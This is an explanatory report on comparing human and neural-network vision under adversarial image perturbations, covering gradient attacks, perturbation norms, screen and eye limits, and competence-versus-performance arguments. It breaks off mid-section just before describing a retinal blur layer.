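# Comparing human and machine vision fairly under adversarial perturbation

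## What an adversarial perturbation is, and how people and networks take in an image

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label for what it shows, such as "bear" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the change is so slight that a person doesn't notice it, or takes it for a little noise, and still names the object correctly. Many people conclude that human vision is more robust, since the change fools the network but not us.

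Researchers have held this view too. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, describe a wide belief that the primate visual system is the "gold standard" and that even the best networks fall short of it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had pointed out that nobody had thoroughly tested whether such perturbations affect people. Comparing people and networks is difficult because they are rarely tested under the same conditions. An attacker computes the perturbation from the network's inner workings, but has no such access to a person's brain. The network receives every pixel equally sharply and usually processes the image once. A person sees sharply only near the point of gaze, but can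 look around for as long as they like.

Elsayed and colleagues also point out that an adversarial perturbation need not be invisible, and that the wrong answer need not be one people would reject, though the term is often misread in both ways. If the definition required either, it would rule out in advance that a perturbation could fool a person. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original picture, assuming that a small change leaves the true content alone. This assumption becomes less reliable as perturbations grow. In one case they mention, a picture of a cat that other researchers had heavily perturbed to pass for a computer began to show computer-like features.

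### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A classifier puts out a probability for every label it has learned. The loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. In training, a computer adjusts the internal weights of the network to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, write the problem in its standard form: find the perturbation δ that maximises

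L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its correct label, f the network, L the loss and ε the budget, that is, the largest perturbation allowed.

An attacker can find such a perturbation using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so it has 150,528 slopes, which a computer can calculate in one backward pass through the network. The attacker then shifts each value in the direction that raises the loss. Each shift alone barely changes the loss, but the effects add up. If every value moves by the maximum allowed amount, ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect because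 about half of its shifts lower the loss.

Doing this once is the "fast gradient sign method", which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, a year after Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial perturbations of this kind. One step is a crude attack, since the slopes change as soon as the picture does. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, a procedure known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the rule for one step under a limit on each pixel value:

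x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ]

The sign keeps the direction of each slope and drops its size, α sets the length of the step, and Π brings any value outside the budget back within it. On a standard set of handwritten digits, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports that a classifier kept 60.2% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 32.5% under twenty steps, both with a budget of 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.02, the two attacks lowered accuracy by about the same small amount.

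Accuracy under attack always depends on the attack used, and a better search for perturbations can only lower it. Some early defences looked good only because they disrupted the gradient, and attackers got round them by adapting their methods. To guard against this, many researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Others run PGD for longer. Guo and colleagues, for example, attacked their networks from 100 random starting points with 250 steps each. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains that Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the perturbation together with a measure of how far the correct label is ahead of the others.

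The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and changes the pixels to raise the probability of "dog". Elsayed and colleagues used targeted attacks, which suit experiments on people because researchers can predict which mistake people should make, not just that they should make one.

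### Two ways of measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers state the budget in one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. One perturbation can be larger than another in one norm and smaller in the other. In a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives an L-infinity norm of 1, the highest possible, and an L2 norm of 1.73. Shifting every value in the same image by 4/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.016 and an L2 norm of 6.1.

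Papers on people and papers on networks often use different norms, so a reader needs a way to convert between them. Dividing an L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square change, a measure of the typical change per value. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that square root is about 388. An L2 budget of 30 is therefore 30/388, or 0.077 of the full range, which is about 20 grey levels. An L2 budget of 3 is about 2 levels. An L-infinity budget of 16 levels on a 256 by 256 colour image reaches its largest L2 norm when every value changes by the full 16 levels. The image has 196,608 values, and the square root of that is about 443, so the largest L2 norm is 16/255 times 443, or about 28. An L2 budget of "30" in one paper and an L-infinity budget of "16" in another may therefore be of similar size.

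| Budget | Colour image | L2 norm | Root-mean-square change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 224 × 224 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| L2, 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.7 |
| L2, 3 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 2 |
| L-infinity, 4 levels | 224 × 224 | at most 6.1 | at most 4 |
| L-infinity, 8 levels | 32 × 32 | at most 1.7 | at most 8 |
| L-infinity, 8 levels | 224 × 224 | at most 12.2 | at most 8 |
| L-infinity, 16 levels | 256 × 256 | at most 28 | at most 16 |
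| L2, 30 | 224 × 224 | 30 | 20 |

Guo and colleagues describe an L2 perturbation of 1 as barely noticeable to people. The perturbations in the first two rows average less than one grey level, which an ordinary screen may not show at all. A smooth shift in brightness and a fine speckle can have the same norm but look quite different, so neither norm measures visibility directly.

### What the attacker knows, and what carries over

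To compute a gradient the attacker needs the network itself, its structure and all its weights. An attack with that access is a white-box attack, and it is the hardest test a system can face. In a grey-box attack the attacker works on a near copy. Guo and colleagues did this with monkeys: they fitted a network to recordings from neurons in the visual system, computed perturbations on the fitted network and showed the results to the animal. Since the copy was imperfect, they treat the effects they measured as a lower bound on what a white-box attack would achieve. In a black-box attack the attacker computes the perturbation on a different system altogether and hopes that it carries over. (Some authors also use "black-box" for attacks that query the target again and again and learn from its answers.)

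Perturbations computed on one network often fool another with a different structure or different training data, which researchers call transfer. Transfer improves when the attacker optimises against several networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on ten networks together, with a large L-infinity budget of 32 levels or more, and tried them on two networks outside the group. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the class of image and the condition. Transfer makes experiments on people possible. The experimenter computes a perturbation on a guide model, the network that stands in for the person, and tests whether it also affects people.

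*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) recounts a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial perturbations if it makes some errors on noisy or naturally varied images. People do make such errors, so the argument implies that there are perturbations for a white-box attack on a person to find. Veerabadran and colleagues add that this does not mean people and networks share the same perturbations.

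### Adversarial training, and how networks fare now

The most reliable defence so far is adversarial training. For each training image, the computer finds a perturbation within a set budget that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Madry and colleagues put this into its usual form in 2017, as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations. This report calls networks produced by adversarial training robust networks, and those trained only on ordinary images standard networks. Searching for the perturbations takes a lot of computation, so developers keep the search short, and many robust networks have trained on attacks of only three steps.

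Standard networks have almost no resistance to a white-box attack. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a 50-step attack on groups of networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the usual benchmark. They tested each group only on images that all its networks had classified correctly before the attack, so every network started at 100%. With an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, a standard ResNet-50, a widely used design, fell to 0%, while the best robust network kept 66%. With an L2 budget of 2, the figures were 0% and 75%. Training on captions instead of class labels does not help by itself. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text, also fell to 0%, while the best adversarially trained version in its group kept 30%. Even at a much smaller L2 budget of 0.25, Klabunde and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 dropped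 from 75.8% to 26.0% (first row of the table above).

Robustness also comes in degrees. Wang and colleagues' L2 group includes four ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Under the attack with a budget of 2, they kept 7%, 25%, 55% and 71%, respectively.

These figures make the robust networks look somewhat better than they are because of how the images were selected. On unselected images, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the strongest ImageNet entry on RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust networks, as 78.8% accurate on ordinary images and 62.1% accurate under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 levels. The newest network in that ranking dates from 2024. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report that four strong robust networks were 71.0% to 79.7% accurate without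 an attack and 42.2% to 62.3% accurate with one. Bunzel also compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

Measured robustness also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues attacked a language model that answers questions about pictures and takes its visual input from the ordinary CLIP network, it still answered 58% of the questions correctly at a budget of 8 levels. They warn against comparing this with the classification figures, because the images, the questions and the loss under attack all differ. The warning applies even more strongly to comparisons with people. A claim that people are more robust than "networks" also needs to specify which networks, because a standard and a robust network can be 60 or 70 points apart under the same attack.

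Adversarial training also affects how well perturbations transfer between networks. Awad and colleagues took 36 network designs, each in a standard and a robust version, and computed perturbations on small networks to test on larger ones, with an L-infinity budget of 16 levels. Perturbations from standard networks reduced accuracy to 33% in other standard networks and 48% in robust ones. Perturbations from robust networks reduced it further, to 27% in standard networks and 13% in robust ones. The budget was eight times what the robust networks had trained for, so their low accuracy is not very surprising. It is more informative that perturbations from robust networks worked better against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on the parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while standard networks rely on patches of texture, and that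 object-part features are more widely shared among networks. They base this on a handful of example images, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, robust networks are also the obvious guide models for perturbations meant to work on people.

### How the human eye and brain take in an image

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, equally sharp throughout. The human eye has high resolution only in the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina that covers roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field. Outside it, in peripheral vision, resolution falls steadily with distance from the point of gaze. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, participants sat 61 centimetres from the screen, so the fovea covered a patch about 5 centimetres wide. The pictures were 14.2 degrees wide, so the fovea of a person looking at the middle took in only about a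 tenth of the area. If part of a perturbation depends on fine detail in the other nine tenths, the eye cannot pick it up and it cannot affect the person's answer. The eye is also more sensitive to some colours than to others, while a norm treats the red, green and blue values alike.

People make up for the narrow fovea by moving their eyes. The gaze jumps to a new point several times a second, in movements called saccades, so a viewer can inspect most of a picture sharply within a second or two. Free viewing affects the comparison in two opposing ways, because it lets more of the perturbation reach the brain but also gives the viewer repeated good looks at the object underneath. Veerabadran and colleagues count the loss of acuity away from the gaze and the limits of attention among the constraints on performance that may hide the competence of a person's visual system.

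Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas, each responding to more complex features than the one before. Object recognition in monkeys and people depends heavily on the last of these areas, the inferior temporal cortex, which Guo and colleagues place about six stages deep. They measured its response by counting neurons' electrical impulses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. That window covers the first pass of signals through the visual areas, which is the closest thing in the brain to an ordinary network's single run from pixels to label.

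According to Elsayed and colleagues, the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, and its later areas send signals back to earlier ones while the picture is still in view. This recurrent processing takes extra time, which a person normally has. The ten networks that Elsayed and colleagues used to compute their perturbations have no such feedback, and each gives its answer after one forward run, however hard the picture is.

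## Choosing the claim and the constraints that must be equal

The argument that human vision is more robust has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network gives wrong labels to the perturbed images.
2. People give right labels to the same images.
3. The test put people and the network under comparable constraints.
4. So human vision is more robust than the network.

Anyone can easily check the first two premises by running the classifier and looking at the pictures. Researchers often leave the third unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, as a comparison between networks shows. Standard networks have almost no resistance to a white-box attack, yet they keep some of their accuracy when the perturbations were computed on another network. A person looking at a perturbation computed on a network has the same advantage.

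Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) reports that studies comparing people and machines rarely considered such constraints. He quotes researchers who saw networks' sensitivity to nearly invisible changes as evidence of "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". Firestone replies that if the eye cannot pick up a change, people's indifference to it is evidence about the eye, not about how the brain processes information. He makes a similar complaint about Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely their answers and internal activity match those of human brains. He points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour despite having a human brain.

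### Four claims that need different tests

"Human vision is more robust" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. The easiest claim to test is that people name more of the perturbed images correctly than a network does when both work as they normally would. A researcher can let people look at the images for as long as they like and compare their accuracy with the network's. The researcher doesn't need to equalise viewing time or the attacker's access, because people normally have time to look and attackers can't inspect the workings of their brains. This comparison would not show why one was more accurate than the other.

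The claim also covers only the kind of change tested. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people and networks on photographs with heavy distortions that were not computed to fool a classifier. On images broken up into mosaics or by digital glitches, people beat most networks, but the best networks matched or slightly surpassed them. When the distortion hid parts of the picture or altered its brightness, networks were usually more accurate. So a claim that people see better in ordinary viewing has to specify adversarial perturbations, since it no longer holds for damaged images in general.

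A narrower claim is that the brain's first pass of visual processing is harder to disrupt than a network's single run. To test it, researchers must remove people's extra time and give both systems the same visual detail. If people do better only when they can look again, the claim is false, even though they still do better in everyday life.

Researchers may instead want to know whether people and networks are sensitive to the same perturbations. They can test whether a perturbation that pushes a network from "cat" to "dog" also pushes people towards "dog", and whether a control perturbation of the same size does not. A shift of a few percentage points in people's answers would be enough, even if people remained far more accurate than the network. Evidence of likeness therefore cannot replace evidence of robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that networks whose internal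 representations are more like people's are not always more robust, although some tests of likeness predicted robustness well, especially those measuring a preference for texture over shape.

The most ambitious claim is that people would resist even the most effective perturbation within the budget. Testing this directly would require a white-box attack on a person, which nobody can carry out. Experiments can refute the claim by finding a perturbation that fools people, but a failed attack shows only that this attack was too weak.

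Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which a network labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a slight perturbation, while people still see a panda. This supports the claim about ordinary viewing. It provides very little evidence about the worst case, because the attacker targeted the network and made no attempt to fool people.

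### Competence and performance

To decide which constraints matter, Firestone borrows a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. The first mistake is a slip and the second comes from limited working memory, so neither shows ignorance of English grammar. But if the same speaker can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, the knowledge is missing. The speaker fails in all three cases, and only further testing can separate the causes.

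Psychologists have used the distinction to revise what they thought about infants. Babies drop their favourite toys, which might mean that they know nothing about gravity, or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore designed a test that needs no hand control, in which infants watched objects either rest on a surface or float unsupported. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so they seem to have had some knowledge of gravity all along.

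A test that removes such obstacles can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they also lack a suitable vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because the researchers had removed the most obvious obstacle, this is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak.

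Firestone calls such tests "species-fair" and suggests three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer. One is to limit machines like humans, for example by making an attacker's perturbation pass through a model of the human retina before it reaches the network. Another is to limit humans like machines, by allowing them only the labels the network can use or showing them the picture only briefly. The third is to give each a task that suits it. For example, researchers who study learning from rewards use water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults, because the same reward would not mean the same thing to all of them. Firestone doesn't expect every study to do all of this, but he asks researchers either to run the extra test or to explain why the constraint makes no difference, as psychologists already do when they compare infants with adults.

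### The dispute over minimal image patches

Firestone's example of a suitable task for each comes from research on how small a piece of a picture can be before it becomes unrecognisable. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of their human participants failed to name the object. Recognition fell suddenly, so people might recognise an aeroplane from a patch with its cockpit and a wheel but not from a slightly smaller one. They called this drop the recognition gap and measured it as the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable patch minus the share who recognise the next one down. The average gap for people was 0.71. Machine vision algorithms had a gap of only 0.14 on the same patches, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses critical features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

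The patches, however, were at the very edge of what people can recognise. A small further cut was bound to make them harder for people to recognise, but there was no reason to expect a machine to reach its limit at the same place. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) therefore searched for patches at the limit of a network, BagNet-33, which can classify pieces of an image as small as 33 by 33 pixels. Their program repeatedly cropped or coarsened an image, kept whichever version gave the highest network probability for the correct label, and stopped when every smaller version fell below 0.5. On the photographs from the original study, the network's average gap was 0.99. This was on a stricter measure than that of Ullman and colleagues, because it compared the last recognisable patch with the best of the smaller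 ones rather than the worst.

In 2019 Srivastava and colleagues reversed the experiment by using a network to pick the patches, and people showed only a small gap on them. By the reasoning of the 2016 study, this would mean that people lack features critical for recognition, a conclusion that Funke and colleagues call overreaching.

The new result is limited to a single network, which was designed to rely on small patches. The gap for people is a difference between shares of participants, while the network's gap is a difference between probabilities it assigned, which can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when a network is overconfident. The stopping rule also guarantees some drop, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would have satisfied it, so it can't explain a gap of 0.99. People and the network still depend on different patches, but the experiment removes the evidence that only people have a sharp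 limit.

The same problem arises with adversarial perturbations. An attacker searches for images that one particular network narrowly misclassifies, and then a researcher shows those images to people. It would be surprising if people failed on them as often as the network did, even if human vision had just as many weaknesses to other images.

### Can matching explain away every difference?

A sceptic could object that a defender of networks can always attribute a difference to yet another unequal constraint, and so never has to admit that the difference is real. Buckner raises the related worry that researchers can define a "competence" in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters can look like a disagreement about facts. A researcher could label anything inconvenient as mere performance.

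Firestone argues that some differences survive a fair test. Besides Nim, he gives an example from machine vision, in which the task is to say whether two shapes in a simple line drawing are the same or different. In 2018 Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on such problems, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone considered other explanations for the failure. Kim and colleagues had ruled out visual acuity, people and networks had the same two possible answers, and nobody had tailored the drawings to people. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can manage similar tasks. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, at least for these networks, though he allowed that another test might overturn the result.

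Later experiments overturned much of it. Kim and colleagues had used small networks of up to six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50, which has many more layers and had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it on 28,000 of the drawings. It reached high accuracy on all the same-or-different problems. Firestone described this result in a footnote as an inefficient, brute-force solution. The network did perform worse on these problems than on problems about spatial arrangement when it was trained on only 1,000 drawings. Funke and colleagues answer that people come to the task after a lifetime of seeing, so comparing how many examples each needs isn't fair either.

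Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, separated the effect of a network's design from that of its earlier training. A ResNet-50 with random starting weights did no better than chance on pairs of squiggles, which confirms the older finding. A ResNet-50 first trained on captions through CLIP reached 97.7% after training on 6,400 images of squiggles. A vision transformer, which can relate any part of an image directly to any other, was given the same CLIP preparation and squiggle training. It averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, none of which it had met in the task, so it probably had not just memorised the look of the squiggles.

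The success was incomplete. One of the five training runs of this transformer did much worse than the others, and a transformer trained on pairs of photographs scored 50% on squiggles, which is chance level. *Why Relational Graphs Will Save the Next Generation of Vision Foundation Models?* (2025) argues, citing earlier studies, that vision transformers often fail at same-or-different judgements. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that vision-language models scored near chance on most of its visual reasoning tasks, but these tasks required more than judging whether two shapes match.

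The same-or-different case therefore supports Firestone's answer less strongly than it did in 2020. Much of the difference came from a constraint missing from his list, the visual experience that each side brought to the test. Some of the difference may still be real. Tartaglini and colleagues mention that honeybees and three-month-old infants can learn the relation, and neither has seen anything like the number of labelled or captioned pictures that these networks trained on. The case also shows that critics cannot dismiss a difference merely by saying that the comparison was unmatched. The original difference stood until an experiment removed it, and an objection that names no constraint and suggests no such experiment gives no reason to discount a difference. To meet Buckner's worry, researchers can also say before the test what competence they mean and which result would count against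 it.

### Why a user may want an unmatched comparison

Someone deciding whether to rely on a vision system may not care about competence. Buckner mentions an attack in which a sticker on a stop sign makes an automated vehicle read it as a speed limit sign. A passenger wants to know how often the car will misread signs and how often a human driver would, even if a person with the same restrictions as the car might have made the same mistake.

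This is a good reason to leave the constraints as they are, but only for the claim about ordinary viewing. The comparison also has to reflect the conditions in which people and machines will be used. A driver glimpses a sign at speed and perhaps in the rain, so the accuracy of volunteers who study a sharp photograph on a screen is the wrong measure. An attacker on the street may not have the car's network weights, in which case a white-box attack overstates the danger. Buckner lists several purposes for comparing minds and machines, including explaining human thought and finding out whether a machine could do a person's job. Tests should be matched if the purpose is to explain human vision, but realistic if it is to replace a worker.

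### Scoring machines against an inflated picture of people

Buckner thinks that unfair comparisons have a common source, which he calls "anthropofabulation". It means wrongly treating the human way of doing something as the only proper way and exaggerating how well people do it. He takes the idea from research on animals. In some studies, researchers tested children on the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with a stranger. They then attributed the children's better results to intelligence, overlooking how much the children's surroundings had helped them.

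In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of the argument, Buckner describes a similar mismatch with fooling images. The network gives something like a quick impression of what a pattern resembles, and researchers compare that impression with a person's considered judgement of what the pattern is. People have quick impressions too, but they can reject them before answering.

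Buckner also questions the argument's first premise, that the network's answer is a mistake. He relies on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks could still classify new, ordinary photographs well. When they stripped the training images of the features that made networks vulnerable, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped. Buckner concludes that the network may be responding to patterns that do help predict what is in a picture, and that people may miss them because their perception is less acute. This makes it harder to call the network's answer unintelligent, though the answer is still wrong for someone who wants to know whether there is a panda in the picture. Buckner also accepts that the security threat remains.

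His argument also doesn't show that people and networks fail in the same way, and he says he isn't trying to prove that. The opposite bias is also a risk. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), which discusses language models, suggests that researchers may judge machines harshly because they reasonably want to avoid crediting them with human abilities on thin evidence. It recommends more experiments, applied to people and machines with the same scepticism.

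### A checklist, and the constraints for each claim

Funke and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist, whose journal version appeared in 2021. They advise researchers to isolate the property they want to study, since people and networks differ in many ways, and to match the test conditions or state where they differ. They also advise researchers to separate what is necessary for a task from what is sufficient, check whether a finding holds beyond the original test, and guard against a human point of view.

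One of their own experiments shows why good scores on both sides are not enough. They asked people and a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. People were right 88% of the time and the network almost always. But the network's accuracy fell to about chance when the lines changed in width or colour, which suggests it had not learned what a closed outline is. BagNet-33, which sees only small patches and so can't follow an outline all the way round, still managed close to 90% because the short lines in the pictures revealed the answer. Likewise, when a perturbation causes both people and networks to make mistakes, the causes may differ.

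Matching one constraint can also make another unequal. *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks* (van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber, 2022) drew on the literature on fair comparisons to test people and networks on ordinary photographs. Both chose from the same twelve everyday categories, and people saw each picture for only 150 milliseconds before a backward mask. But the pictures appeared about 13 degrees to the left or right of where they were looking, and 150 milliseconds is too short to move the eyes. People therefore had to rely on peripheral vision, a handicap that the networks didn't share.

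The table shows which constraints a researcher must equalise before a result can support each of the four claims.

| Constraint | People do better in ordinary viewing | Human first-pass processing is more robust | Both are sensitive to the same perturbations | People resist the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detail that reaches each system | No | Yes | Yes | No, but the attacker must allow for it |
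| Time to look and process | No | Yes | No | No, but the claim must state it |
| Question and permitted answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker's knowledge of the system | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice of the original images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earlier training and experience | No | Only if the claim is about design | No | Only if the claim is about design |

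## Equating what reaches each system: screen, eye and peripheral vision

A person and a network rarely receive the same image, even when a researcher gives both the same file. Some of the perturbation can be lost at the screen or in the eye, before recognition begins. Researchers can use the file format, image size and viewing distance to estimate how much is lost. They can make the comparison fairer by ensuring that more of the perturbation reaches the person, or by removing the same part of it from the network's input.

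### What the screen removes

An ordinary screen has 8 bits, or 256 levels, for each of its three colours, and a standard image file stores the same whole numbers. Attacks compute fractional values, but saving the picture rounds them, so a pixel value raised from 120 to 120.25 returns to 120. When the L-infinity budget is below half a level, rounding removes the whole perturbation. People then see the original photograph, and naming it correctly is no evidence about how they see the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues note that the perturbation in the well-known panda picture is smaller than one level, so a standard 8-bit file can't store it. Firestone also points out that some perturbations are absent from the screen.

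Some researchers use budgets so small that rounding to the screen's levels can remove much or all of the perturbation. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) included attacks with an L-infinity budget of 1/1020, a quarter of a level. Klabunde and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.25. A shift must be at least half a level to survive rounding, and about 16,000 shifts of that size use up the 0.25 budget, so at most 11% of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image could still differ from the original on the screen. With an L2 budget of 1, all of them could.

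An easy check is to save the perturbed picture in the format that people will view, load it again and run the network on it. If the network now gives the right answer, there is no longer a difference between human and machine to explain.

Pixels near the ends of the brightness scale can also lose part of a perturbation, because a pixel at level 250 can't go up by 32. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by compressing their photographs into the range from 40 to 215 before adding perturbations of up to 40 levels. Rescaling can remove a perturbation too. When software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, a fine checkerboard of +8 and −8 averages to zero, though a perturbation made of broad patches would mostly survive. Enlarging a picture does less damage, although any smoothing between pixels weakens the finest patterns.

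### What the eye can resolve

How fine a pattern looks depends on the angle it takes up in the visual field. For a picture of width w at distance d, that angle is

2 × arctan(w / 2d)

The pictures in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues were 15.24 cm wide and viewed from 61 cm away, so they spanned 14.2 degrees of visual angle. If such a picture is 256 pixels wide, it has 18 pixels per degree. The finest pattern it can show alternates light and dark pixels. Each cycle takes two pixels, so the limit is 9 cycles per degree.

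A person with 20/20 vision can resolve details of one sixtieth of a degree, or about 30 cycles per degree. This figure includes blur from the eye's optics, because people read eye charts through those optics. At the point of gaze, the picture is coarser than this limit, so a viewer can see even its finest pattern if the contrast is high enough. A viewer who needs glasses but isn't wearing them may not see it.

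Away from the point of gaze the limit drops quickly. Geisler and Perry published a widely used formula for this in 1998. It estimates the lowest contrast at which people can detect a pattern of f cycles per degree at e degrees from the point of gaze:

contrast needed = (1/64) × exp(0.106 × f × (e + 2.3) / 2.3)

Contrast here is the difference between the lightest and darkest parts of the pattern divided by their sum. In the example, the middle of each edge is 7.1 degrees from the centre of the picture and the corners are 10 degrees away. For someone looking at the centre, the formula gives these values:

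| Cycles across the image | Cycles per degree | Contrast needed at the point of gaze | At the middle of an edge | At a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (the finest possible) | 9 | 4% | 77% | Invisible at any contrast |
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.5% | 11% | 20% |
| 32 | 2.25 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

On a standard screen, moving mid-grey pixels up and down by 1 level produces a contrast of about 1.7%. Four levels produce about 7%, and 32 levels about 51%. People therefore can't detect any of these patterns at 1 level, even where they are looking. At 4 levels, they can see the patterns in the middle of the picture, but only the coarser parts near the edge. At 32 levels, they can see nearly everything except the finest detail near the edges and corners.

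These estimates favour the attacker because they assume that the whole budget goes into one pattern. They also assume mid-grey. In a dark area at level 40, a shift of 4 levels gives a contrast of about 22%, and Elsayed and colleagues noticed that some of their perturbations seemed to exploit dark areas. The formula predicts what people can detect, but a pattern slightly below that limit might still influence a few answers.

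The loss also depends on how fine the perturbation is. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how fine the patterns were in perturbations of 4 levels computed on several networks, and found little energy in the coarsest patterns and more towards the fine end. The finest band they analysed separately runs from 56 to 112 cycles per image, or about 4 to 8 cycles per degree in a picture 14.2 degrees wide. At 7% contrast, a person looking at the centre of the picture could see this band there but not at the edges.

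Losses at the screen and the eye can therefore explain why people ignore perturbations of about one level or less, but not why they also resist much larger ones. Shao and colleagues note that even clearly visible noise does not fool people under natural viewing conditions, and illustrate this with a perturbation of 30 levels.

### Viewing distance in online experiments

In a laboratory, a fixed chair or a chin rest keeps the viewing distance roughly constant, but participants in an online experiment sit where they like. The picture from the example would span 21.6 degrees for a participant at 40 cm and 10.9 degrees for one at 80 cm, so its finest pattern would have about 6 cycles per degree for the first and 12 for the second. By Geisler and Perry's formula, the first would need a contrast of about 3% to see the pattern at the point of gaze, and the second about 5.5%. Online participants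 also use their own screens, so the physical size of the picture varies too.

Not knowing how far online participants sit from the screen is a bigger problem when a study finds no effect, because they may have been too far away for enough of the perturbation to reach them. If the perturbation changes people's answers more than a control does, enough of it must have reached them, whatever the distance. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking participants to match a rectangle on the screen to a bank card, which gives the size of the display, and then estimating the distance from the position of each person's blind spot.

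### Early stages and peripheral vision

The word "peripheral" has two meanings in this literature. In "peripheral vision", it refers to position in the visual field. When Firestone writes that Elsayed and colleagues limited "a peripheral processing stage", he means an early stage of the visual system, as opposed to the central processes that recognise objects.

Early limits on what a person sees overlap with the limits of peripheral vision, but they are not the same. Screen rounding happens before any visual processing and affects the centre of the picture as much as the edges. The wide spacing of receptors towards the edge of the retina is both an early limit and a peripheral one. Crowding, in which neighbouring shapes become jumbled when a person isn't looking straight at them, is a limit of peripheral vision. Blur in the eye doesn't fully explain it, because crowding affects shapes that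 are easy to see on their own.

Researchers can remove most of the limits of peripheral vision by letting people move their eyes, but eye movements can't reveal a change that the screen has rounded away.

### Giving the network an eye

Instead of improving what people receive, researchers can limit the network. Elsayed and colleagues did this with a retinal layer, a step that blurs each picture before the network processes it. The blur increases with distance from the centre, on the assumption that the viewer is looking there. It works as follows:

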